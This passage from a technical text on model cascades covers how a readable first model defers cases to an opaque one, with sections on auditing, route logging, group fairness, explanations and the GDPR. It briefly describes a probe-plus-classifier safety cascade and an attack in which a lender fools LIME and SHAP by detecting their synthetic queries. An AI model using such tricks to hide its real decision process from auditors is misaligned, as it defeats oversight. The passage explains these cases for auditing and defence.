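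The choice between these designs depends on which mistakes matter most. In Anthropic's system, a false alarm by the probe only triggers one run of the larger classifier, so engineers can set the threshold low and catch more harmful exchanges. The larger classifier never checks the exchanges that the probe clears, and a low refusal rate does not show how many of them were harmful. In the two-sided design, the larger model checks neither the probe's confident approvals nor its confident refusals, so mistakes of both kinds stand, and the probe wrongly refuses some harmless users. The deferral rates also measure different things. If harmful requests became more common, Anthropic's rate would rise even if the probe recognised every one with certainty, whereas the rate in the two-sided design would stay about the same.

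## Auditing which decisions rest on the opaque model

If one black box makes every decision, an auditor can measure how often it is wrong, but nobody can check its reasons. In a cascade with a readable first stage, people can check the first model's decisions by reading the model, though not the second model's, and the operator can record which model made each decision. With the threshold at 0.80, the lender's record would list the 8,000 applications decided by the simple model separately from the 2,000 decided by the complex one.

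### What to record for each decision

The record should let someone else reconstruct which model decided each case. Suppose the simple model would approve a loan applicant with a confidence of 0.78. That is below the threshold, so the complex model decides the case and refuses the loan.

| What to store | In this example | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| The input, as the models received it | Income, savings, missed payments | Rerun the models |
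| The first model's answer and confidence, or the rule that matched | Approve, 0.78 | See whether deferring changed the decision |
| The threshold at the time | 0.80 | Check that the case should have been deferred |
| Exact versions of the models and the gate | Simple 2.1, complex 5.0 | Test the right models |
| The model that answered, and its answer | Complex, refuse | Count each model's decisions and errors |
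| Anything that overrode the normal route | Nothing | Find cases that took the wrong route |

If the lender records only "refuse", an auditor can't tell which model produced the refusal. The auditor may be able to work this out by rerunning the simple model on the stored applications, by hand if the model is a short rule list. But if the lender has since retrained the model or changed the threshold, the answer may be wrong, and the auditor would have no way to notice.

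The last row covers cases such as an unavailable fallback. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade of two small Qwen language models on 128 school mathematics problems. The first model wasn't confident enough on 89 of them. When the researchers made the larger model unavailable, the cascade returned the first model's answers to those 89 problems anyway, and the number of right answers fell from 41 to 27. A log that recorded only which model answered would make it look as if the first model had been confident about all 128.

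*ACAR* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a system of several language models that stores the random seed, a fingerprint of the prompt template and details of the software in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The paper states that rerunning a task with the same inputs gives the same outputs, which seems optimistic for commercial models. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) warns that even a detailed record can't guarantee this, because of random sampling and changes at the provider. Storing the answers themselves is safer. Anyone can still recompute the route from the stored confidence and threshold, even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

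A model's name may not identify its version either, since some providers offer names that always point to their latest release. In a fictional example from Schmalbach, a company tests its contract summaries on a model version from March. By the time a customer complains about a missing exception, the same name points to an April version that handles exceptions differently. In a cascade, a new version of the first model could also shift its confidence scores, so the same threshold would defer different cases.

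Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" for every answer, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. If the provider withholds a detail, the receipt must record that it was withheld and why. Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight platforms in April 2026 and found that none offered a complete receipt.

It is easier to find out which model handled a request than to rerun the decision, which requires the request's text. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can record the model, the time and the caller even when the operator has turned off logging of the text.

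Such a log can also reveal private information about users, because the choice of model depends on what they wrote. Chen studied RouteLLM, which routes each request to either a strong or a weak language model. RouteLLM sent medical requests to the strong model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. From twenty logged choices per user, Chen could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, with an AUROC of 0.71. Chen calls the medical results exploratory because the language models that labelled requests as medical had failed an accuracy check. A cascade's log would carry the same risk if deferral depended on the topic, so the operator should limit who can read it.

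### What a log can miss

Suppose a company tests a cascade on old cases, but a programming error lets the gate see the correct answers. The company could then learn little from the results about how the cascade will do on new cases. Hu and colleagues point out that a valid run and an invalid one can have the same final answers, number of calls and total cost. An auditor who sees only this information can't tell which run is valid.

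Their program logs every call in order, then checks, for example, that the gate called a model before using its output. In tests with planted faults, these checks caught 99.8% of the faults that left a trace in the log, but none of the cases in which the gate read something without logging it.

To find unlogged reads, Hu and colleagues rerun the gate with its permitted inputs held fixed and change one thing it shouldn't have access to, such as the correct answer. If the gate's decision changes, it must have used that information. This caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads with no false alarms. In a separate test, accepting the faulty logs would have changed the conclusion of 784 out of 2,304 comparisons between ways of running a cascade. These faults were all planted, though, and the method relies on the program that writes the log being trustworthy.

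A lender could use the same method on a live system. To check whether the gate's decision depends on which branch took an application, an auditor can change only the branch and see whether the gate routes any application differently.

### Which model makes the errors

The lender's complex model decides 20% of the applications but makes 400 of the cascade's 910 errors, or 44%. It is wrong on 20% of its cases, while the simple model is wrong on 6.4% of its cases (510 out of 8,000).

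The complex model gets the hard cases, on which the simple model would have made 700 errors, so it isn't the worse of the two. Still, people can trace only 56% of the mistakes to a readable reason, not the 80% that readers might assume from a transparency of 80%.

In general, if the fallback answers a share $d$ of cases with an error rate of $e_2$, and the first model has an error rate of $e_1$ on the rest, the fallback's share of all errors is

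$$\frac{d\,e_2}{d\,e_2 + (1-d)\,e_1}.$$

The gap can be much larger than in the loan example. On the bike rental data, Heile and colleagues' single deferring tree had error rates of 1.6% for answered cases and 14.9% for deferred ones. If a cascade had the same error rates and deferred a quarter of its cases, the black box would make about 76% of the errors.

### Sampling each stage separately

Checking decisions is slow, so auditors usually check a sample. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, they need about $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/m^2$ cases. For the complex model's error rate of 20% and a margin of 4 points, they need to check about 385 deferred applications.

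If the auditor samples from all applications instead, only one in five will be deferred, so it takes about 1,925 applications to get 385 deferred ones. With a deferral rate of 5%, it would take 7,700. Neither sample would help without a record of the route, because the auditor couldn't tell which applications the complex model had decided.

It is therefore better to sample each stage separately. Suppose the auditor checks 385 applications from each and finds 77 errors by the complex model and 25 by the simple one. Adding these up gives an error rate of 13.2%, which is too high because half of the sample comes from the complex model's cases. Each stage has to count in proportion to its share of all applications:

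$$0.2 \times 20.0\% + 0.8 \times 6.5\% = 9.2\%.$$

This is close to the true 9.1%. The table shows the margins of error for three ways to choose 770 applications.

| Sample | Complex model's error rate | Simple model's error rate | Whole cascade's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (about 154 deferred) | ±6.3 points | ±1.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 385 from each stage | ±4.0 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.1 points |
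| 223 deferred, 547 kept | ±5.3 points | ±2.0 points | ±1.9 points |

The split in the last row is the best for estimating the whole cascade's error rate, but it is barely better than the others. An equal split is almost as good for that purpose and provides much more information about the opaque model.

The auditor should also review the cases the simple model decides, because the complex model never checks them. Kumaresan's system accepts an answer if a fast model gives it three times in a row, which happened on 33% of 1,510 tasks. If that answer is wrong, no other model corrects it.

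To find out whether the fallback would have done better on the cases the first model kept, the auditor has to run it on a sample of them. There doesn't seem to be a shortcut. Kumaresan tried to estimate each model's contribution from signs such as how similar its response was to the final answer, but these estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of actually leaving a model out.

All of this assumes the auditor can find out the right answers. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the auditor needs some other standard to judge those cases, such as an expert's opinion.

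### Certifying the rules and reviewing the rest

Ferry and colleagues suggest treating the two stages differently. Because people can read the rules, it might be possible to certify that the system works properly and safely on the cases the rules cover. A committee of experts could then verify the opaque decisions. The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of their paper, which doesn't set out what a certificate would require. (The certificate of optimality from HybridCORELS, described earlier, is a different thing.)

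A certificate would first have to state exactly which cases it covers. This is easy with rules or a deferring tree because, as Schwartz and colleagues note, the readable model also decides what to defer. With several trees in a row, Heile and colleagues' program can list every combination of conditions that leads to the black box. It drops impossible combinations, such as those that require the same value to be at most 20 in the first tree and over 25 in the second.

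It would also have to show that each rule is accurate enough, because the average accuracy can be high even when one rule is poor. In the companion rule list for juvenile delinquency, the four rules together were 88% accurate, but the fourth was right only 52% of the time. Testing every rule takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a rule's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 new cases that the rule classifies without error. If the rule covers 2% of cases, the tester has to search about 15,000 to find that many.

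Experts would then have to judge whether each rule makes sense. The rule that predicts failure for any crowdfunding campaign launched before the 18th of the month probably wouldn't pass, however well it did on test data. The certificate would apply only to one version of the rules and to cases like those in the test. Retraining can produce rules that cover quite different cases, even with the same settings.

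The committee's work grows in proportion to the deferral rate. With the threshold at 0.80, it would review 2,000 loan decisions, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. At 0.95, it would review 5,000, which would take about 833 hours. If the experts were always right, the first 2,000 reviews would remove 400 errors and the next 3,000 another 360, a drop from one error in every five reviews to about one in eight. Real experts would get some cases wrong, particularly the hard ones.

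Deferral rates can easily be this high. Heile and colleagues' trees had to defer roughly 40% of cases to stay close to XGBoost on every dataset.

A more basic problem with expert review is that the black box gives no reasoning to check, so experts can verify a decision only by deciding the case themselves. If they do this for every deferred case, the black box provides only a second opinion, and the lender could send those cases straight to people. A sample of about 385 cases is enough to monitor the black box's error rate, whether it decides 2,000 cases or 200,000.

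### What the transparency figure leaves out

Transparency counts every decision equally, whatever is at stake. Suppose the simple model decides 80% of loan applications, which average $5,000, and defers the other 20%, which average $50,000. The opaque model then decides the applications that account for 71% of the money requested. An auditor could report transparency by amount as well as by number. Reporting it separately for each outcome is also useful, because the simple model may predict only one of them, as in Wang's cascade for juvenile delinquency.

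An auditor also can't work out a system's transparency from its answers alone. Ferry and colleagues draw four cascades that give identical answers for every possible case, although their simple models cover different regions.

Suppose a lender's black box refuses everyone with an income below $10,000, and these people make up 15% of applicants. If the lender adds the rule "if income is below $10,000, refuse", transparency rises by 15 points and no decision changes. This is still an improvement, because those applicants now get a reason that anyone can check. But two lenders could agree on every applicant and still report transparencies of 65% and 80%. The figure depends on how a system is built, so an auditor needs access to the system or its records to verify it.

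If the gate is a neural network, even a complete record won't show why it deferred a case. A hand-written gate avoids this problem. *LogRouter* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about computer logs. The system scores each question on its length and on three kinds of wording, such as "compare" or "over time". Each of these four factors adds at most 0.25 to the score, and a total of at least 0.5 sends the question to the larger of two language models. Anyone can recompute the score, so an auditor could explain why each question went to a particular model. But the auditor couldn't explain any of the answers, because both models are opaque.

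### When the readable model learned from the opaque one

A readable first stage can depend on the opaque model even for cases it answers alone. The logistic regression in online cascade learning, for example, learned from GPT-3.5's answers, including the wrong ones.

Suppose a language model tends to refuse self-employed applicants whatever their finances, and a lender uses its answers to train a set of rules. One of the rules might be "if self-employed, refuse". The lender would correctly count refusals under this rule as transparent, because the rule is the reason for them. An auditor can see the bad judgement in the rule and ask the lender to remove it, which wasn't possible while it was hidden in the language model. The same bias would be harder to spot in a logistic regression that spread it over the weights of hundreds of words.

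Comparing the two models' answers won't expose a mistake the first model inherited from the fallback. If the fallback is right on 80% of cases in a two-class problem and the first model agrees with it 95% of the time, the first model is right on between 75% and 85% of cases. An auditor who treated the fallback's answers as correct would report 95% accuracy, so auditors need correct answers from another source.

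The dependence is weaker for methods such as hybrid rule sets, which fit rules around an existing black box. Training uses the black box's predictions to choose which cases the rules should cover, but scores the rules against the true outcomes. If the lender replaces the black box, the rules are as accurate as before, though they may no longer cover the best cases. A gate trained to predict when a particular fallback will do better has a similar problem when that fallback changes. For each version of the first model and the gate, the lender should record the source of the training labels and the fallback used in training.

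### When the threshold changes

A lender can move thousands of decisions from one model to the other by changing the threshold, without retraining either model. The table shows how raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 affects the 10,000 applications.

| | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 80% | 50% |
| Simple model's error rate on the cases it keeps | 6.4% | 3.0% |
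| Complex model's error rate on deferred cases | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| Complex model's share of all errors | 44% | 82% |
| Whole cascade's error rate | 9.1% | 8.2% |

Both models seem to have improved a lot, though neither has changed. The middle band is harder than the simple model's other cases and easier than the complex model's other cases, so moving it from the simple model to the complex one lowers both error rates. This would happen even if the total number of errors stayed the same. If the complex model were right on only 88% of the middle band, the same as the simple model, the two error rates would still fall to 3.0% and 15.2%, but the cascade would still make 910 errors.

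The lender should therefore log every threshold change, with the date, the old and new values, the reason and the person who approved it. An auditor who compares a model's error rates before and after a change has to allow for the cases that moved from one model to the other.

With good records, the lender can also test some changes in advance. If it wants to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, it already has the simple model's answers for the applications scored between those values and can work out what would have happened. To test raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, it first has to run the complex model on the applications in that range, because that model has not been run on them before.

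With companion rule lists, which decisions rest on the opaque model can vary from one user to the next, so the record for each decision has to include the level the user chose.

Some changes have the same effect without changing the threshold. Suppose an engineer recalibrates the simple model by temperature scaling with $T = 2$ and leaves the threshold at 0.80. A new score of 0.80 corresponds to an old score of 0.94, so the cascade would now send nearly all of the middle band to the complex model, even though the log of threshold changes would be empty.

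## Whose cases reach the opaque model

A cascade's transparency is an average, and it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants. With the threshold at 0.80, the decisions might divide like this:

| Group | Applicants | Simple model decides | Complex model decides | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
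| Everyone else | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

Recent immigrants are a fifth of the applicants but half of the people whose cases reach the opaque model.

### Why deferral is uneven

The first model is least confident about cases that are rare in its training data, close to the line between the classes, or poorly described by its few inputs. A recent immigrant with a short credit history could easily be all three.

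Applicants can be deferred because the data contain few borrowers like them, even if all of those borrowers repaid. With the usual correction for small leaves, a threshold of 0.90 would defer applicants in the earlier leaf of four borrowers who all repaid, but not those in the leaf of 400. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in the Adult income data into cells whose members match on every recorded variable. They found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

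Rarity can also lower a group's deferral rate. Without the correction, the four-borrower leaf has a confidence of 100%, so the tree keeps all such cases, including those it gets wrong. A low deferral rate for a small group may therefore reflect overconfidence.

Rule lists can make it even harder for a small group to get a readable decision. With the penalties used earlier, a rule as accurate as the black box has to cover more than 10% of cases. If a group makes up only 8% of applicants, a rule for that group alone has to be over 1.25 points more accurate than the black box. Ferry and colleagues also limited their search to the 300 or fewer candidate rules that covered the most people, which excluded rules about small groups first.

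Uneven deferral isn't always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that predict how students will answer questions, found that abstention rates rose from 15–18% in school Years 5–8 to 22–29% in Years 9–11, most likely because older students get harder mathematics. The rates were nearly equal by gender, at 19–22%.

### Languages and dialects

The most direct evidence on cascades comes from *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* by Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026). They paired small language models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with larger ones (3 to 4 billion) and gave them multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The gate sent the larger model the half of all questions on which the small model's top two answers were closest in probability.

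Across nine combinations of model family and test, the deferral rates of the most and least deferred languages differed by 3 to 30 percentage points. Hossen and colleagues then tried equal quotas, deferring half of the questions in each language. The table shows averages over the nine combinations.

| Language | Deferral rate, shared ranking | Accuracy, shared ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
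| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English speakers got the larger model least often and lost some accuracy as a result. But they were already the best served, so equal quotas widened the average gap between English and Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points. The quotas barely reduced total accuracy. In three of the nine combinations, Bangla rather than English was the least deferred language.

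On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the Qwen cascade's deferral rates differed by 11 percentage points between languages, yet the cascade was no more accurate than if it had deferred questions at random.

A group can also lose out because the system sends too few of its cases to the better model. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, studied a router that judges a question's difficulty by its length. African American English and the English of second-language writers often leave out small words, as in "when X air" for "when did X air", and the router treats the shorter question as easier. Among 37,704 pairs of learners' sentences and corrected versions, it sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected one 1,272 times and to a stronger model 474 times. In the other 95% of pairs, both versions went to the same model. Two formulas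 that estimate reading difficulty had the opposite bias, because missing punctuation makes a sentence look more complex.

Koul found no measurable loss of accuracy from this routing on a set of short factual questions. The models' uneven accuracy across varieties of English was a bigger problem. Claude Opus, the strongest of three models, correctly answered 60% of questions in standard English, 52% in African American English and 48% in Indian English. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32%, 32% and 26%. Opus had the wider gap between varieties but was still much more accurate than Llama on all of them.

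Either stage may be the fairer one. *Command A* (2025), a report on a family of language models, describes tests in which models summarised CVs after the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender. Smaller models tended to be more biased than larger ones. *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2023) notes that a network's deeper layers can be accurate and still biased. It uses an early-exit network, a cascade inside a single network, and accepts confident answers from the shallower layers. It also adds a fairness penalty at every exit, so any improvement may not be due to the early exits alone.

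### How abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

More evidence comes from *selective classification*, another name for using a reject option, in which the cases the model abstains on get no answer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets where models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube. A model that learns to look for the tube will miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still untreated.

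Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it did much less for the group with the lowest accuracy:

- On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. The second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.
- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
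- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The model was more likely to be wrong about this group when it was confident.

Jones and colleagues prove that when a group's confidence scores follow a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution (counting scores for wrong answers as negative), abstaining more raises the group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

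They also give a condition for groups that start above 50%. They compare the model with an even-handed one that abstains on the same share of right answers in every group, and on the same share of wrong answers. For the worst group to do at least as well as under that model, the following must hold when the threshold first starts to rise (restated here in terms of abstention rates):

$$\frac{\text{worst group's abstention rate}}{\text{other groups' abstention rate}} \ge \frac{\text{worst group's error rate}}{\text{other groups' error rate}}.$$

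If the model is wrong on 30% of one group and 10% of everyone else, it has to abstain at least three times as often on the first group, though doing so doesn't guarantee a good result.

These findings apply only partly to a cascade, because they cover only the cases the model answers. Suppose the first model is right on 46% of a group of 1,000 people. It gets 220 right of the 400 it is unsure about, but only 240 of the 600 it is confident about. If it abstains on the 400, its accuracy on the rest is 40%, so abstaining seems to have hurt the group. But if a fallback gets 320 of the 400 right, the group's overall accuracy rises to 56%.

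The harm from confident mistakes does carry over, as with the 360 cases in this example that the simple model gets wrong but does not pass on. A group can therefore have high transparency because the simple model is confidently wrong about its cases.

### Deferring with a fairness term

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained the first model to take the second decision-maker's weaknesses into account. Their training minimises

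$$\text{loss of the whole system} + \alpha \cdot \tfrac12\,(\text{gap in false positive rates} + \text{gap in false negative rates}).$$

The gaps are between two groups, such as black and non-black defendants, and they cover final decisions by either decision-maker. If the second decision-maker is biased against a group, the first can reduce the gaps by deferring fewer of that group's cases.

In experiments on COMPAS data, when the second decision-maker was strongly biased, the first model learned to defer the two groups' cases at different rates to counteract the bias. In another test, the researchers reversed 30% of the second decision-maker's predictions for people below the average age. The first model then deferred fewer of those people's cases, and the system was more accurate than one with ordinary confidence-based deferral at the same overall rate.

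The second decision-maker, however, was simulated. Its data included whether each defendant later reoffended violently, which reveals the correct prediction for those who did. A fallback given only the same record as the first model would help less. Training also requires each person's group and examples of the second decision-maker's choices.

### What deferred people gain and lose

In the loan example, the complex model lowers the error rate on deferred cases from 35% to 20%. If this holds for both groups in the table at the start of this section, the overall error rate falls by 7.5 percentage points for recent immigrants and by 1.9 points for everyone else. The drop is larger for recent immigrants because a larger share of their cases is deferred, which also means that a smaller share of their decisions is readable.

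But the complex model may have learned from the same small number of immigrants. If it is only 2 points better than the simple model on their deferred cases, it falls short of the 5-point gain the lender requires for deferral, and the simple model should decide those cases. A plain confidence threshold would defer them anyway, so the lender needs to measure how many errors each deferral removes in each group, as well as the deferral rates.

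Soen and colleagues warn that uneven deferral in a loan system could also leak demographic information about applicants. In their example, a random applicant has a 20% chance of being a recent immigrant. The chance is 50% if the simple model deferred the applicant's case and 12.5% if it kept the case.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that institutions could also deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would prefer not to serve.

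### Thresholds and quotas for each group

The lender could set a lower threshold for recent immigrants, so that the simple model keeps more of their cases. Cutting their deferral rate from 50% to 20% would mean keeping 600 more of their applications. If the complex model is 15 percentage points more accurate on those, the change adds 90 errors, all in the group it was meant to help. A higher threshold for everyone else would also narrow the gap in deferral rates, but it would make more decisions opaque.

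Either change requires knowing who belongs to which group when the decision is made. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that this information may not be available in practice. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, the groups depended partly on the right answer, which nobody knows in advance.

In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues analyse systems in the UK that withhold uncertain predictions and leave those cases to a person. They argue that a single threshold for everyone can amount to indirect discrimination if it sends more people from a protected group into a slower and less consistent process. An organisation can defend this as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but it has to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues say these include a separate threshold for each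 group.

A threshold that depends on race treats people differently because of race, which could lead to a claim of direct discrimination. UK law allows almost no justification for that. It is even less certain how a court would treat a cascade, since the second model may be as quick and consistent as the first. The disadvantage to people sent to it would then be that they don't get a readable reason for the decision.

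Other remedies don't need a person's group at the time of the decision:

- **Better inputs.** A record of rent payments could help the simple model assess someone with no credit history. It costs money to collect, and Sargeant and colleagues warn that alternative data can carry past discrimination into new decisions.
- **Training for the worst group.** Jones and colleagues used a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Abstaining then helped the worst group consistently, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels for the training data.
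- **Borrowing evidence.** O'Neill and Costello's classifier handles a small cell by checking its prediction against the larger groups the cell belongs to. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers, as when 50 of 100 identical people repaid.

A system can also defer cases because a prediction looks unfair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for readable patterns of possible discrimination. In the paper's illustration, 90% of black people with a master's degree get a prediction of low income, compared with 40% of others with the same degree. If someone fits such a pattern, the program compares their prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group. If the prediction still looks unfair, the program normally defers the case when the classifier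 was confident and reverses the prediction when it was not. A human reviewer can see why the program flagged a case, but reversing a decision partly because of race carries the same legal risk as a separate threshold.

### Age and sex in a published rule list

Ferry and colleagues' four-rule employment list, shown earlier, predicts "employed" for a householder's husband who is in the oldest age group and has no disability. It predicts "not employed" for a wife with otherwise identical answers, because the first rule covers every woman in that age group. Anyone can see this difference by reading two lines of the list.

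This list was a research example, but if a lender or employer used such a rule for real decisions, the written rule would be strong evidence of discrimination. Two of the three other lists that Ferry and colleagues printed for the same data contain the same rule about older women, and the third predicts "not employed" for nearly everyone in the oldest group, so the problem wasn't limited to one method.

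AdaBoost, the fallback, decides the remaining 27% of cases. It learned from the same census data and may use age and sex in the same way, but nobody can tell by reading the model. An auditor would have to change only the sex in many deferred cases, as in the earlier test of a gate. Removing sex from the inputs might not be enough, because other answers can correlate with it.

Deleting the offending rule could make the problem harder to find. Without it, an older foreign-born woman with a disability matches none of the remaining rules, so her case goes to AdaBoost. If AdaBoost also predicts "not employed" because she is a woman, the decision is the same but the reason is no longer visible.

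## What can be explained to the person affected

Suppose a lender puts three readable rules in front of XGBoost:

- If the applicant has missed at least three payments in the past year, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the loan term is over five years and income is under $30,000, refuse.
- Otherwise, if savings are at least half of the loan, approve.

XGBoost decides everyone else. The lender refuses two applicants, Anna and Ben.

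Anna missed four payments, so the first rule applies. The lender can give her that rule as the actual reason, and it is a sufficient explanation in the sense described earlier, because everyone who meets the condition gets the same answer. The rule doesn't mean she would have got the loan if she had paid on time, because XGBoost might then have decided her case and refused her.

Ben missed one payment, earns $28,000, has saved $2,000 and wants to borrow $10,000 over four years. No rule applies to him, so his case goes to XGBoost, which refuses him. Because the rules also determine which cases go to XGBoost, the lender can explain exactly why Ben's did. Neither refusal rule applied, and he had saved too little for automatic approval.

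This tells Ben that the cascade would have approved him with savings of $5,000 and nothing else changed. A black box alone offers no such readable route to approval. But Ben still doesn't know why XGBoost refused him, or whether it would have approved him with savings of $2,500. Frost and colleagues give no explanation when their rule list defers a case, and they accept that such a system may be unsuitable where regulators require explanations for everyone.

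### What LIME and SHAP would tell Ben

LIME and SHAP are widely used to explain a single prediction by a black-box model. LIME creates many variations of Ben's application, runs XGBoost on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to his. SHAP takes the difference between Ben's score and a typical applicant's and divides it among his inputs.

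Suppose XGBoost estimates a typical applicant's risk of default at 15% and Ben's at 40%, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Ben differs from the typical applicant in two ways that matter, his low income and his missed payment. Either one alone would raise the risk to 20%, but together they raise it to 40%. The low income therefore adds 5 percentage points if SHAP considers it first and 20 if SHAP considers it second. SHAP averages the two, so it attributes 12.5 points to the low income and, by the same calculation, 12.5 to the missed payment.

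The two contributions correctly add up to 25 points, but Ben could easily misread them. Without the missed payment, his risk would be 20% and the lender would approve him. From the contributions, he might expect a risk of 27.5%, still too high for a loan. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) object in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that methods like SHAP estimate which inputs matter without showing how the model combines them.

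LIME's formula can be wrong. Schwartz and colleagues note that users typically don't know how accurate such an approximation is, or how far from the original case it holds. Zhong and colleagues tested LIME on three credit datasets, using a set of rules as the lender's model so that they knew the real reasons. LIME's explanations for refusals also fitted 19.8% of the applicants the model approved in the FICO credit-risk data, 15.7% in the German credit data and 3.3% in a set of loan applications. Explanations taken from the rules themselves fitted none of them. The test seems to have pooled the explanations from many queries, so any single LIME explanation would have fitted fewer approved applicants.

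A dishonest lender can also manipulate these methods. LIME's made-up applications often combine values that no real applicant has, such as an age of 20 and a credit history of 30 years. The lender could train a program to recognise these applications and score them with a harmless model, while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one. LIME's explanation would then describe the harmless model. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this attack on both LIME and SHAP in 2020. Less blatantly, the lender could try several settings and send the applicant the explanation that makes the lender look best.

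### When a rough explanation is good enough

For many uses, an approximate explanation is enough. If SHAP lists two missed payments as the biggest factor in Ben's case, and he has missed only one, he can ask the lender to correct its data. It doesn't matter much whether the size of the contribution is right. But the approximation might leave out the incorrect input, so the lender should also send him all the data it used.

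If Ben wants to know what to change, the lender can rerun his application without the missed payment. If the system approves it, the lender can tell him, "We would have approved you without the missed payment." That statement is exactly true of that version of the system, even though nobody can follow how XGBoost reaches its decisions.

The lender has to rerun the whole cascade for this, because a change to the application can also change which model decides it. XGBoost might approve Ben for a six-year loan because the monthly payments would be lower. But the second rule would refuse that application before it reached XGBoost, so advising him to ask for a longer term would be a mistake.

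A tested change is weak evidence about whether the decision was fair. Many different changes might have led to approval, and the lender can choose which ones to mention. It could tell Ben that a higher income would have been enough and leave out that a different postcode would also have led to approval.

### A readable fallback or a human reviewer

The lender could replace XGBoost with an ordinary decision tree, as Heile and colleagues did in one of their tests. Ben's reason would be longer than Anna's but just as exact. The drawback is any accuracy the tree loses on the deferred cases, which XGBoost was meant to improve.

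Another option is to let XGBoost approve deferred applications but have a person review the ones it would refuse. If it would refuse 40% of 2,000 deferred applications, the person would have 800 to review, which would take about 133 hours at ten minutes each. Every refusal would then come from a rule or from someone who can give reasons.

Those reasons explain the decision only if the employee actually makes it. An employee who sees XGBoost's score and nearly always follows it may write down a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The lender could reduce this risk by hiding the score until the employee has decided.

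### What exact reasons give away

Each exact reason also reveals part of the model. A competitor who sees a bare refusal learns about one application, but Anna's reason applies to everyone with three or more missed payments. A competitor could copy the rules by submitting enough made-up applications. Applicants could also game the rules, for instance by borrowing $5,000 from a relative for a week to pass the savings rule.

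Zhong and colleagues propose a defence that makes each reason narrower while keeping it true. If the rule is to refuse anyone with an income under $5,000, the lender might tell a 19-year-old that the reason was "income under $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true because the model refuses everyone who fits that description. Their program picks the extra conditions so that as few people as possible in the data meet all of them.

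In simulations, attackers sent up to 2,000 queries to copy the model. On the FICO and German data, copies built with the narrowed reasons usually matched the original model less closely than copies built with the full rules. Sometimes the narrowed reasons helped attackers hardly more than having no explanation. The benefit of narrowing the reasons was less clear on the loan applications.

This secrecy harms the applicant. The 19-year-old might wait two years and be refused again, because age never mattered. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could have split its rule at age 20 without changing any decision, and the narrowed reason would then be one of the model's own rules. They would also warn applicants that there may be other reasons. Their answer defends the explanation as true, but the explanation still points the applicant to something irrelevant.

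In a cascade, reasons taken from the first-stage rules don't reveal how the fallback model decides, so a competitor can't use them to copy it. A competitor can learn something from tested changes to an application, since each one shows how the fallback would treat another application.

### The GDPR after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on how explanation duties apply to a cascade, so the comments on cascades in the rest of this section are interpretations of general rules.

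The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The key ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, yet the information the assessment firm gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

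The Court held that people in her position have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, which applies even when the system is complicated.

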